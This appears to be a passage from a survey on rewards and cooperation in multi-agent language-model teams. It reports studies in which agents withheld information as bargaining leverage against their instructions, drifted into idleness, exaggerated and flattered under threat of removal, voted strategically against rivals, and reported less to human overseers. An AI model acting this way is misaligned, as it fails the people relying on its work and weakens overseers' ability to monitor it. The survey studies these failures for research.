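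In a game between two teams, agents could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56% at training step 50 to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12% by steps 180–200. Hostility fell, but wider cooperation did not grow much. Agents kept 20% of their tokens at step 50 and 47–58% late in training, while the common pool never received more than 1%.

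In separate tests of oversight, the agents kept refusing to take part in harmful actions, but their reporting to human overseers fell persistently in two of three scenarios.

*Avalon-M1* interprets the game results as a shift towards conditional cooperation, which lasts when others enforce it or when it benefits the agent within the game, and declines when it depends on trust. Part of this shift may have been caused by a training objective other than the shared reward. The developers used this objective for tasks such as building up wealth over a long period, to make agents more averse to risk, and hare is the cautious choice in a stag hunt. No experiment has tested this explanation. Finding out what the shared reward contributed would require training the same model with individual rewards and having it play the same games.

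### Paying for the team's best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, did train an individually rewarded version, although with much smaller models. Their teams consist of four copies of one model with no leader, roles or turn order. Each copy works on its own and decides when to send messages and when to read them. Every agent receives the reward

*R* = *S*(1 − λ × min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed)),

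where *S* is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.25. The tokens are the team's total. A successful team that spends half its allowance gets 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and one that spends all of it gets 0.75. A team that fails gets 0 however little it spends. If the researchers had also charged failed teams for tokens, a team that was likely to fail could have improved its score by giving up early.

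This reward penalizes effort, but the whole team shares the penalty. An agent that stops working saves tokens for the whole team, and if the team then fails, every member loses equally. Suppose three agents use their full allowances while the fourth stays idle, and the team succeeds 60% of the time. The expected reward is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.49. If the fourth agent also uses its full allowance, the reward for success falls to 0.75, so its work is worthwhile only if it raises the team's chance of success above 65%.

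Jha and colleagues base the reward on the team's best answer, because an average would reward each agent for being right individually. Suppose four agents search different parts of a maze and one finds the exit. The team has solved the problem, but its members' average success is only 0.25. To raise the average to 1, all four would have to reach the exit, so they would have less reason to divide up the search. The researchers expect agents under such a reward to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. They also rejected a sum over agents, because it would give larger teams a higher reward just for their size.

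The paper compared shared and individual rewards on two tasks. In one, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward and 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, minus the penalty for tokens.

An agent's number helps only its teammates, so an individually rewarded agent gains nothing by sending it. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game. During training, more and more of the individually rewarded agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending them. These agents also shared one set of weights, which was not enough to make them cooperate. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams eventually settled on an efficient routine in which each agent sent its number to everyone once.

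In the other task, each agent looked for the exit in its own copy of a maze of rooms, and any of them could find it alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant. With shared rewards, turning off messages between agents lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

The researchers explain that reports from teammates help each agent find the exit and earn its own reward. This is a better reason for an agent to read messages than to send them. Both versions had first learned from demonstrations that included messages, so the individually rewarded agents may have kept reporting out of habit.

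Larger teams made the number task harder. If each number gets through with a probability of 0.9, an agent in a team of four receives all three missing numbers 73% of the time, but an agent in a team of 16 receives all 15 only 21% of the time. The teams, which had trained with four members, still did much better than the alternatives when they had eight, but every method struggled with 16.

Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions could change in another run. The 80-point gap in the number task is less likely to be due to chance. It is the clearest evidence so far that shared reward can make language-model agents cooperate where individual reward does not, at least when each agent holds information the others need.

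### Lazy agents and frozen subagents

Shared reward has also produced language-model agents that contribute very little. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied pairs in which one agent plans and monitors the work while the other does the reasoning. One agent often came to dominate while the other did almost nothing, so the pair worked much like a single agent. Their remedy includes measuring how much each agent's contribution influences what happens next.

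This problem resembles that of the lazy footballer, although the two agents here have different roles. It seems most likely when one agent can do the whole task by itself. In the number task, no agent could succeed alone. One member could stay silent, read the other three numbers and submit the full list, but if two stayed silent, nobody had all four numbers and the team failed. In *Avalon-M1*, the deadline made parallel work valuable, and the penalty for hiring too few specialists discouraged the chief executive from working alone.

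Kimi K2.5 can split a task among up to a hundred subagents. According to *Avalon-M1*, Kimi K2.5's developers train only the orchestrator, which assigns the work, and keep the subagents frozen, because it is unclear how to divide credit among many learning agents and training them all is unstable. If the subagents do not change, the orchestrator can learn from the team's result which assignments tend to work, without adapting to teammates that are also learning. However, the subagents do not learn from the team's result, so they cannot become better at helping each other.

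### Rewards for individual contributions

Another way to discourage laziness is to pay agents for their own contributions as well as the team's result. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, do this in a system called MAC-SPGG, which treats teamwork as a public goods game in which players move in turn. Three language models from different developers work on a problem one after another, each seeing some or all of the earlier work. The last model's answer is the team's answer. Each agent receives

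*Rᵢ* = −*ℓᵢ* + γ*cᵢ*²/*B* + (ρ/*n*)*C* − (*P* if *C* is below *B*),

where *ℓᵢ* is the cost of the agent's output, *cᵢ* is the score of its own answer, *C* is the score of the final answer, *B* is the score needed for success and *n* is the number of agents. The designer chooses γ, ρ and the penalty *P*.

In an invented example, γ is 1, ρ is 1.5, *P* is 1, and success requires a score of 0.8. An agent loses 0.2 for producing an answer that scores 0.6, and the final answer scores 0.9. The agent's reward is −0.2 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.70. If the final answer had scored 0.7, the team would have failed and the agent's reward would have been −0.2 + 0.45 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.40.

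Liang and colleagues prove that if γ, ρ and *P* are large enough, the game has only one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes. But one of their conditions is that ρ/*n* exceeds the highest marginal cost of improving an answer. An agent that could raise the final score directly would then gain from its own share of the reward alone, as in a public goods game whose multiplier is greater than the number of players. The reward removes the dilemma by giving more for good work. The proof also assumes that every answer has at least some value, so contributing nothing is not an option.

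In the experiments, each model has a separate controller that chooses its text-generation settings, and training adjusts this controller. When each model saw only the previous one's work, the system raised accuracy from 79% to 93% on school mathematics problems and from 72% to 78% on general knowledge questions. The researchers compared results with the whole system on and off, so they did not show whether rewarding agents for their own answers helps beyond rewarding them for the team's.

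In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, with each agent seeing only part of the table. They rewarded each message according to how much it helped the other agents identify the best option.

For each agent, a program calculates the probability of the correct option given what that agent knows. If a message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for one listener, the listener's surprisal (−log₂ of the probability) falls from 2 bits to 1. If it does the same for two listeners, the message is worth 2 bits, before some adjustments. An agent gains nothing by repeating a rating that everyone already knows, and it receives a penalty for inventing one. It also receives a reward for asking questions, based on how much a truthful answer would help,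 and for using the information it has in its own choice and calculations.

The value of a message is a kind of difference reward, since it compares the information the team has with and without the message. The program can calculate it exactly because it has access to the whole table. In an open-ended software project, nobody could list every relevant fact and which agents have it.

As a control, Chen and colleagues trained the same models in the same environment but rewarded only the team's final result, an approach they compare to MAGRPO. They tested both versions on seven new collaboration tasks. The table gives average scores across the seven, calculated from their totals.

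| Model | Before training | Trained on team result only | Trained with information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Information rewards did better with all three models, by about 3 to 3.5 points per task. Training on the team's result alone improved results only slightly. On a benchmark in which the agents hold different facts, Qwen3-8B agents trained with information rewards disclosed 74% of their private facts, up from 69% before training. But when Chen and colleagues checked three of the tasks for failures, the share of conversations in which an agent withheld information had not fallen.

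### Whether each agent needs its own credit

Language models can learn to work as a team without separate credit for each agent, as *Avalon-M1* and the number task show. But separate credit may help them learn faster or better. The information rewards are the best evidence for this, although they also gave the models much more feedback, including on their arithmetic. A researcher could separate the two effects by scoring every message in the same way but giving all agents the team's average score.

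The benefit of separate credit probably also depends on how much computing is available. General Reasoning compared about 3,200 to 14,400 runs in each training step, so errors in credit could average out. A smaller laboratory that can do only a few hundred runs would gain more from a precise signal.

Rewarding an agent for its contribution to the team is also different from rewarding it for its own success. In the number task, agents rewarded for their own correct lists stopped sending their numbers. A difference reward would have given them a reason to keep sending, because the team fails if two or more members hold back their numbers. The team also fails if any one agent does nothing, because that agent's number is missing. Each agent in a successful team would therefore have received a difference reward of 1, the same as the team's reward if we ignore the penalty for tokens. When every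 agent is essential, the shared score already measures each agent's contribution.

Shared and individual rewards differ more when agents can replace each other. If either of two agents could solve a problem alone, the team still succeeds when one does nothing, so the idle agent receives full credit under a shared reward. Designers therefore have more reason to measure individual contributions when agents' abilities overlap than when each agent has an ability the others lack.

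The evidence is much weaker for agents that learn separately. In *Avalon-M1* and in the experiments by Jha and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the agents in a team share one set of weights. Sharing weights may help prevent laziness, as it did in the game Fetch. A shared score may work less well for a coder and a reviewer with separate weights, because the coder's training would not improve a reviewer that had stopped contributing.

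## Experiments that state the incentives in the prompt

Many experiments with commercial models leave the weights frozen and state the reward in the prompt. A researcher can then change only the sentence that describes the reward and see whether the model acts differently. This can show how the model responds to a described incentive, but not what the same reward would do in training. In the number task by Jha and colleagues, more and more of the individually rewarded agents held back their numbers as training changed their weights. A frozen model given a description of that reward might hold back its number at once, or it might keep sending it regardless.

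Researchers often add a record of earlier rounds to the prompt, so a model can adapt within a run even though its weights are frozen. It loses that adaptation when a new run starts with an empty record.

### When helping costs nothing

In a public goods game, a player loses something by helping the group. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that loss to see whether agents would help when they had no reason not to.

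Ten agents work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can request information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy.

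The agent that submits a finished task earns $10,000 for it, so sending information does not change the sender's own revenue. But the prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others, so an agent that follows it should send whatever its teammates ask for.

The researchers tested eight models, using the same model for all ten agents in a team. They compared each team with a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as possible. The program completed 204 tasks on average.

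A team can fall short of 204 because its agents are unwilling to share or because they are bad at the job. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A team that does badly in the first version and well in the second seems able to do the work but unwilling to share. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

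| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 appeared able to do the work but unwilling to share information. It came close to the maximum when software did the sharing, but completed only about a sixth as much when it had to share information itself. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed.

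Partial withholding can make a team fail even when its members answer most requests, because each task needs several pieces. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. If four missing pieces each arrive independently with a probability of 0.6, all four arrive only 13% of the time. This calculation doesn't predict the team's output, because agents can ask again in later rounds.

The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling, yet it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When software made the requests instead, its output dropped by two thirds. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, down from 95%. GPT-5-mini showed a similar but smaller drop, from 95% to 71%. Not submitting these tasks is a failure to do the job, perhaps because the automatic requests overwhelmed the agents. For these two models, the first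 version does not cleanly separate unwillingness from inability.

The paper's data do not show that more capable models generally cooperate less, although its title suggests that they do. Across the eight models, the correlation between a common measure of capability and the number of tasks completed was 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but eight models are too few to rule out a substantial relationship in either direction. Still, o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, so a team cannot count on a stronger model to be a better teammate. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

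### Why some models withheld information

Each agent wrote down private thoughts before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini also wrote about bargaining and trade far more than the other models did. The researchers conclude that these two models withheld information as a deliberate strategy, not because they misunderstood the task.

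In one of their own examples, though, an o3 agent seems to have misunderstood the rules. It planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but it would have retained the information anyway, because senders keep a copy. The published prompt uses the word "transfer" for sending information and does not include this rule, although an agent could work it out by checking its own list after sending something. Under the rules of the game, an agent lost nothing by helping, but o3 may have thought it would lose its information, which would have given it a reason to bargain.

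The researchers also describe the environment as having no financial framing. But the prompt places the agents in a company, tells them to maximise revenue and shows a "Revenue Board" with each agent's earnings. This framing may have encouraged some models to act like traders.

### Instructions, payments and hidden information

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original task. The first added explicit steps to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they need, send what others request and submit tasks immediately. The second paid an agent $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each truthful piece of information it sent. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts. The table shows the change in tasks completed.

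| Model | Explicit steps | $1,000 payment | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

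With the payment, o3 went from 34.4 tasks to 100.0, GPT-5-mini from 78.7 to 137.3 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.5 to 137.3. These totals match the percentages in the table, but the paper's text gives the gains for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as 50–80%, which is slightly too high for DeepSeek-R1. The appendix also lists lower starting totals for these two models, 75.2 and 84.4, with much wider margins of error, which would put the gains at about 83% and 63%. Both models clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

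The payment is an individual reward for helping. In theory, even a tiny payment should be enough to make an agent send if it is otherwise indifferent. But mentioning the payment in the prompt also signals that the designer wants the agent to send. The explicit steps give the same hint without money, which makes them a useful comparison. Only o3 gained more from the payment than from the steps, so it provides the best evidence that the money itself mattered. Even with the payment, its team completed less than half of what the simple program did.

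It is also unclear whose gain the models were pursuing. They were instructed to maximise total revenue, and a model could reasonably count the bonuses towards that total. If so, the payment gave it a reason to send even if it was pursuing only the team's gain.

Payment per message can also encourage agents to send things nobody needs. With the bonus, Gemini-2.5-Pro sent 126 truthful pieces of information for every 100 requests, up from 108, without completing noticeably more tasks. The researchers cancelled duplicate transfers so that agents could not earn money by resending the same piece. An operator who paid for messages would need a similar rule.

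Hiding information had mixed effects. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing teammates' earnings made some agents competitive, while Claude may have used the public information to coordinate. But they hid three things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Claude's results also varied so much between runs that its 15% drop with the information hidden could be due to chance.

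### A shared goal when effort is costly

Tokens were free in that experiment, but Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents pay for their own. Each of five small models has a store of energy and loses some with every token it writes. The cost of *T* tokens for a model with *S* billion parameters is

0.015 × *T* × √*S*.

A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. In each of 30 rounds, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops working until another agent donates some.

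The researchers compared a "competitive" goal, where the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy, with a "cooperative" goal, where the prompt tells each agent to maximise the total energy of all agents. The competitive goal is closer to an individual reward than to within-team competition, because agents gain nothing by outranking each other and are rivals only when they pick the same job.

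| Model | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Rounds active, total-energy goal | Share of actions spent donating, total-energy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated under the own-energy goal. Under the shared goal, the smaller models gave energy to the two larger ones, which kept running out, and the smaller models sometimes shut down as a result. The shared goal mostly changed which agents were active. The team's total activity, found by adding up the columns, was about 109 agent-rounds under the own-energy goal and 112 under the shared goal.

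The donations also seem to have worked against the goal in the prompt. Under the shared goal, Qwen3.5-9B earned only about 0.36 units from jobs for each unit it spent, so the group lost about 0.64 units for each one. To get the highest total, the team should usually have left it switched off. The agents may have misjudged what it could earn, or responded to the idea of helping the group without working out whether donations would help.

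Hansen and colleagues report that every agent spent more energy than it gained under the shared goal. This makes cooperation look worse than it was, because they count donations as spending but not as gains for the recipient. A donation leaves the group's total unchanged, and the donated energy is lost only when the recipient spends it without earning it back.

Communication had a clearer benefit. When agents recommended jobs to each other before acting, they chose the same job about 13 times per run under the own-energy goal and 9 times under the shared goal. Without recommendations, they did so about 21 times under both goals. The difference between the two goals could partly be due to donations, since agents that donate or have shut down cannot pick the same job as another agent.

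In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. This also used up the agent's turn, so it could not earn anything from a job that round. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, and only under the own-energy goal. However, agents with that goal more often recommended the same job to several teammates while avoiding it themselves, which reduces each teammate's likely reward without using up a turn.

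The experiment used five runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs. It is good evidence that a stated goal can change who helps whom, but weaker evidence of the effect's size, especially for larger commercial models.

### Competing to survive a debate

Hansen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a threat to agents' survival had worse effects. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss a task over several rounds, each seeing the others' earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would be "removed from the platform". This is within-team competition, since the agents work on the same task but only one can win.

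The tasks were hard search questions, research proposals and persuasive essays. For the search questions, the researchers measured the share of correct answers. For the other two, they measured factuality by splitting each answer into claims, looking for evidence online and having a language model rate each claim as false (0), partly true (0.5) or true (1). They also tested a version with a fair judge, an extra agent that scored each proposal and gave advice after every round.

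| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition lowered all three scores, most clearly on the open-ended tasks. Agents also exaggerated the value of their own proposals, attacked their rivals and used more alarming language. A language model rated these behaviors and flattery from 0 to 4, and the average rating for the essays rose from 0.27 to 1.18. One explanation is that sounding better than its rivals can help an agent win an essay debate, while boasting cannot change the one correct answer to a search question.

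The fair judge reduced this behavior and partly restored factuality but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need. In another version, agents voted on which proposal was worst. They voted more strategically as the rounds went on, giving rivals bad reviews to avoid elimination.

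This is a harsh form of competition. The prompt combined a single winner, a zero-sum description and a threat of removal, and the researchers did not test these separately. A small bonus for the best proposal might do much less harm. The researchers judged what the agents wrote, not how much work they did, so the experiment does not show whether competition affected effort.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

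Some researchers leave agents self-interested and change the rules of the game so that cooperation is in their interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games, among them a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

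In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract can change these payoffs. If the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, a lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

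A mediator chooses moves for players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, giving each a payoff of 2, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who refuses while the other delegates would then face a defector and get at most 1. This requires no payments, but the players have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

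Repeating the game lets players punish a defection in later rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect for the rest of the game. The first to defect gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 when δ is above 0.5. At 0.8 it is 4, so a player who defects should lose more points than they gain, on average.

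The fourth method was reputation, in which players changed partners every round but could see what each new partner had done before. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

For contracts and mediation, each agent proposed terms, and the group voted on which proposal to use. The table gives the average result on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

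| Method | Models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Almost all the models defected when there was no method to support cooperation. The prompt told them to maximise their own points, which defection does, so this does not show what they would do if an operator told them to maximise the team's result. In the information-sharing experiment, some models got an instruction of that kind and still withheld information.

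The last column is encouraging for operators who choose between frozen models, because switching to the highest earners favors models that cooperate with each other when contracts, mediation or repetition are in place. Otherwise, it favors defectors. The models don't learn in this simulation, but the population changes because users drop the ones that do badly.

Contracts seem to work best partly because they leave agents with an easy decision. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. The weaker models also accepted winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to winning mediators. But a contract can only reward actions that someone can observe. A program can easily check whether a player cooperated in a game with two choices, but it would have more trouble checking whether a reviewer read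 the code carefully, which is the problem Holmstrom's teams face.

### Whether models respond to each other

Repetition and reputation can encourage cooperation only if players respond to what others have done. In the reputation games, the models reliably punished defection, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They were much worse at rewarding cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good reputation brought little benefit.

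In the first round of the reputation games, all the models except the Gemini ones chose the uncooperative action 50–100% of the time in the public goods game and in the traveler's dilemma, a price-setting game. The models that punish defection then had many defections to respond to.

Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less when they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, even though in theory this information helps a player tell justified punishment from selfishness. Long histories may be hard for the models to use.

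### Bargaining over the split

Contracts with different terms can support the same cooperation but divide the gains differently. In Hua and colleagues' Escape Room game, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can gain 10. Any transfer to the helper between 1 and 10 points leaves both better off than if nobody pulls the lever. A transfer of 2 leaves the helper with 1 point and the other agent with 8, while a transfer of 9 reverses those scores.

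*Shapley-Coop* gives the agents a basis for agreeing on a single transfer amount by having them estimate each other's Shapley value, the average amount an agent adds to the group's result. Neither agent can gain anything alone, and together they gain 9, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5, which gives the transfer of 5.5.

The calculation is easy here because both agents know all the payoffs. In the booking team, the agents would first have to agree on what the program would have scored without the tester, and each has a reason to give an estimate that favors itself. Bargaining also uses tokens that could have gone into the work. Bargaining seems most useful when agents represent different operators who will divide a real fee. If one operator owns all the agents, there is no money to divide among them, and a clear instruction may be simpler.

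### How much depends on the wording

All these experiments may be measuring a reaction to the particular words in the prompt. Hansen and colleagues accept this about their own work and warn that different phrasing could change behavior a lot.

In the information-sharing experiment, the explicit steps raised DeepSeek-R1's total from 93.5 tasks to 166.4, slightly above Gemini-2.5-Pro's 164.8 with the same steps. The steps changed no payoffs and only spelled out how to reach a goal already in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 had been a distant fourth without them, so a ranking of models by cooperativeness can depend on a few lines of text. But Gemini-2.5-Pro's total changed by less than 3% under each of the three interventions, so some models are much less sensitive to them than others.

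Other researchers have changed the prompt wording to influence cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues mention prompts that give a model a prosocial persona or encourage it to think long term. They point out that this approach relies on every user choosing to write such a prompt, whereas a contract can also work with selfish agents.

In part of their own experiment, they tested whether models respond to the numbers in a prompt by varying the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9. With a fixed partner, this made little difference, which is consistent with theory because all these values are above the threshold of 0.5. With changing partners, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely. An agent protecting its reputation should do the opposite, so this result suggests that the models were not weighing future rewards as the theory assumes.

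A researcher could test whether a model responds to the payment or to the wording of the prompt by writing the same incentive in ten different ways and combining each version with several payment sizes. In the information-sharing task, for example, the payment could be $0, $10 or $1,000 per message. If behavior changed with the amount but not with the phrasing, the model would be responding to the incentive. If a payment of $0 produced as much sharing as $1,000, the behavior would be due to the prompt's mention of sending messages rather than the payment.

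## Teams that mix models from different developers

To train a team on one shared reward, someone has to be able to change every agent's weights. General Reasoning could do this for *Avalon-M1* because all its agents run on one model that the company controls. The operator of the booking system cannot change the weights of Copilot, Claude or Codex. In principle, the three developers could each train their own model on the same team score, because each update needs only that score and the text their own model read and wrote. But all three companies would have to agree to do this and run the same projects many times.

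An operator who combines closed models can usually only state payoffs in the prompts, set up contracts between the agents, or choose and replace members. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, a payment for each message nearly tripled the output of o3 teams but did not raise that of Claude Sonnet 4 teams. In a team that combined the two models, offering this payment might change the behavior of only one of them.

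An operator who replaces the agent with the lowest score for its own work may drop the wrong one. In the booking team, that agent is the tester, but the team would lose more without it than without the reviewer.

Sometimes nobody controls all the agents' goals. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde considers agents from different providers that serve different users, and recommends contracts and mediators for such cases because they can also work with selfish agents.

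### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers worked on cooperation between unfamiliar agents long before language models. In the 1990s, designers wrote formal languages that all agents were supposed to share. Later, agents learned their own signals through reinforcement learning, but these signals suited only the task and the partners they had trained with.

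In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to work well with teammates it has never met, without earlier coordination. Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. In one common approach, the agent has a list of possible teammate types and updates its estimate of each teammate's type as it watches them act. Hu and colleagues (2020) worked on zero-shot coordination, in which agents have to cooperate with new partners without joint training, and reported gains in the card game Hanabi.

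Joint training can cause errors when agents are later combined with new partners, as a hypothetical example shows. Two pairs of agents train separately to build booking systems, each pair on a shared reward. The first pair learns to write dates with the day first, and the second with the month first. Both conventions earn the full reward. If an operator then combines one agent from each pair, a booking for 3 April, written 03/04, becomes a booking for 4 March. A date like 25/04 would reveal the problem, because there is no 25th month, but 132 dates in the year have a second valid reading. The agents need to agree on a format. Promising both of them a larger share of the team's reward would not correct the mistake, because neither gains from it.

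Language models can agree on conventions by asking each other, but they often fail to. In one of Davidson and colleagues' experiments, one agent gave map positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Both agents were copies of xAI's Grok-3, so even identical weights don't guarantee a common convention.

### Pairs that have to share a map

That mix-up happened in an experiment where Davidson and colleagues gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze. Each copy hid about half the cells, but together the two copies showed the whole maze. The agents talked in ordinary language with no set format, and both had to agree to each move. The score is the fraction of the shortest route that they completed. If the shortest route has eight steps and a pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

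In a test of 32 models, nearly every model did reliably worse when working with a copy of itself than when working alone, so working with another agent is hard even when the agents are identical.

They then tested a smaller selection of models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and xAI in pairs of two different models. Results depended on which model wrote the first message. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. Both are OpenAI models, though their training histories differ. Order also affected the results of pairs from different developers.

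The quality of the opening message seems to explain much of this difference. When o3 talked to its own copy, it opened by setting out a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing cells. When it answered gpt-4.1-mini, it partly copied its partner's looser style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. In another test, a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models that continued without it, although o3 had seen only half the maze. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking. An operator can apply this without access to model weights by having the strongest model write first.

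A stronger partner did not always help. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite did well with gemini-2.5-flash, also from Google, but did not improve with OpenAI's stronger gpt-4.1. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than the two did together. Claude Sonnet 4 may be an exception. When it worked with gemini-2.5-flash or gpt-4.1, the pair scored higher than either model did with a copy of itself, but the difference was within the margin of error.

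Same-model pairs also disagreed less, with odds of a dispute 0.60 times those of mixed pairs. If half of mixed conversations contained a dispute, about 38% of same-model conversations would. But agreement is not always a good sign. Grok-3-mini kept its results high with partners from other developers, and it challenged their wrong moves instead of deferring to them.

Davidson and colleagues varied the team but not the reward. Every pair had the same goal and was told that the game was timed and ranked on a leaderboard. Many pairs failed even though the agents had no conflict of interest, so better incentives alone would probably not have helped them much.

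The information agents send each other may matter more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that name only their preferred action with agents that also give probabilities. In one of its theoretical examples, the first agent's evidence makes an action 70% likely to be right. The second agent's evidence lowers this to 55%. The first agent also has a clue that is useless alone but lowers the estimate to 45% when combined with the second agent's evidence, so the agents should choose the alternative.

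If the agents name only actions, the second one still recommends the action, and the first never learns about the doubt. If they exchange percentages instead, the first agent can work out the right choice. With these numbers, agents that name only actions miss the best choice a quarter of the time.

In the maze, however, asking language models to write out probabilities was often no better than having them name an action, because the probabilities were biased. Results improved consistently when Shi and colleagues corrected the bias and put the corrected probabilities in the models' context. This method requires past cases with known answers, but not access to the models' weights. It could be especially useful in a mixed team whose models are overconfident to different degrees.

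### Training different models together

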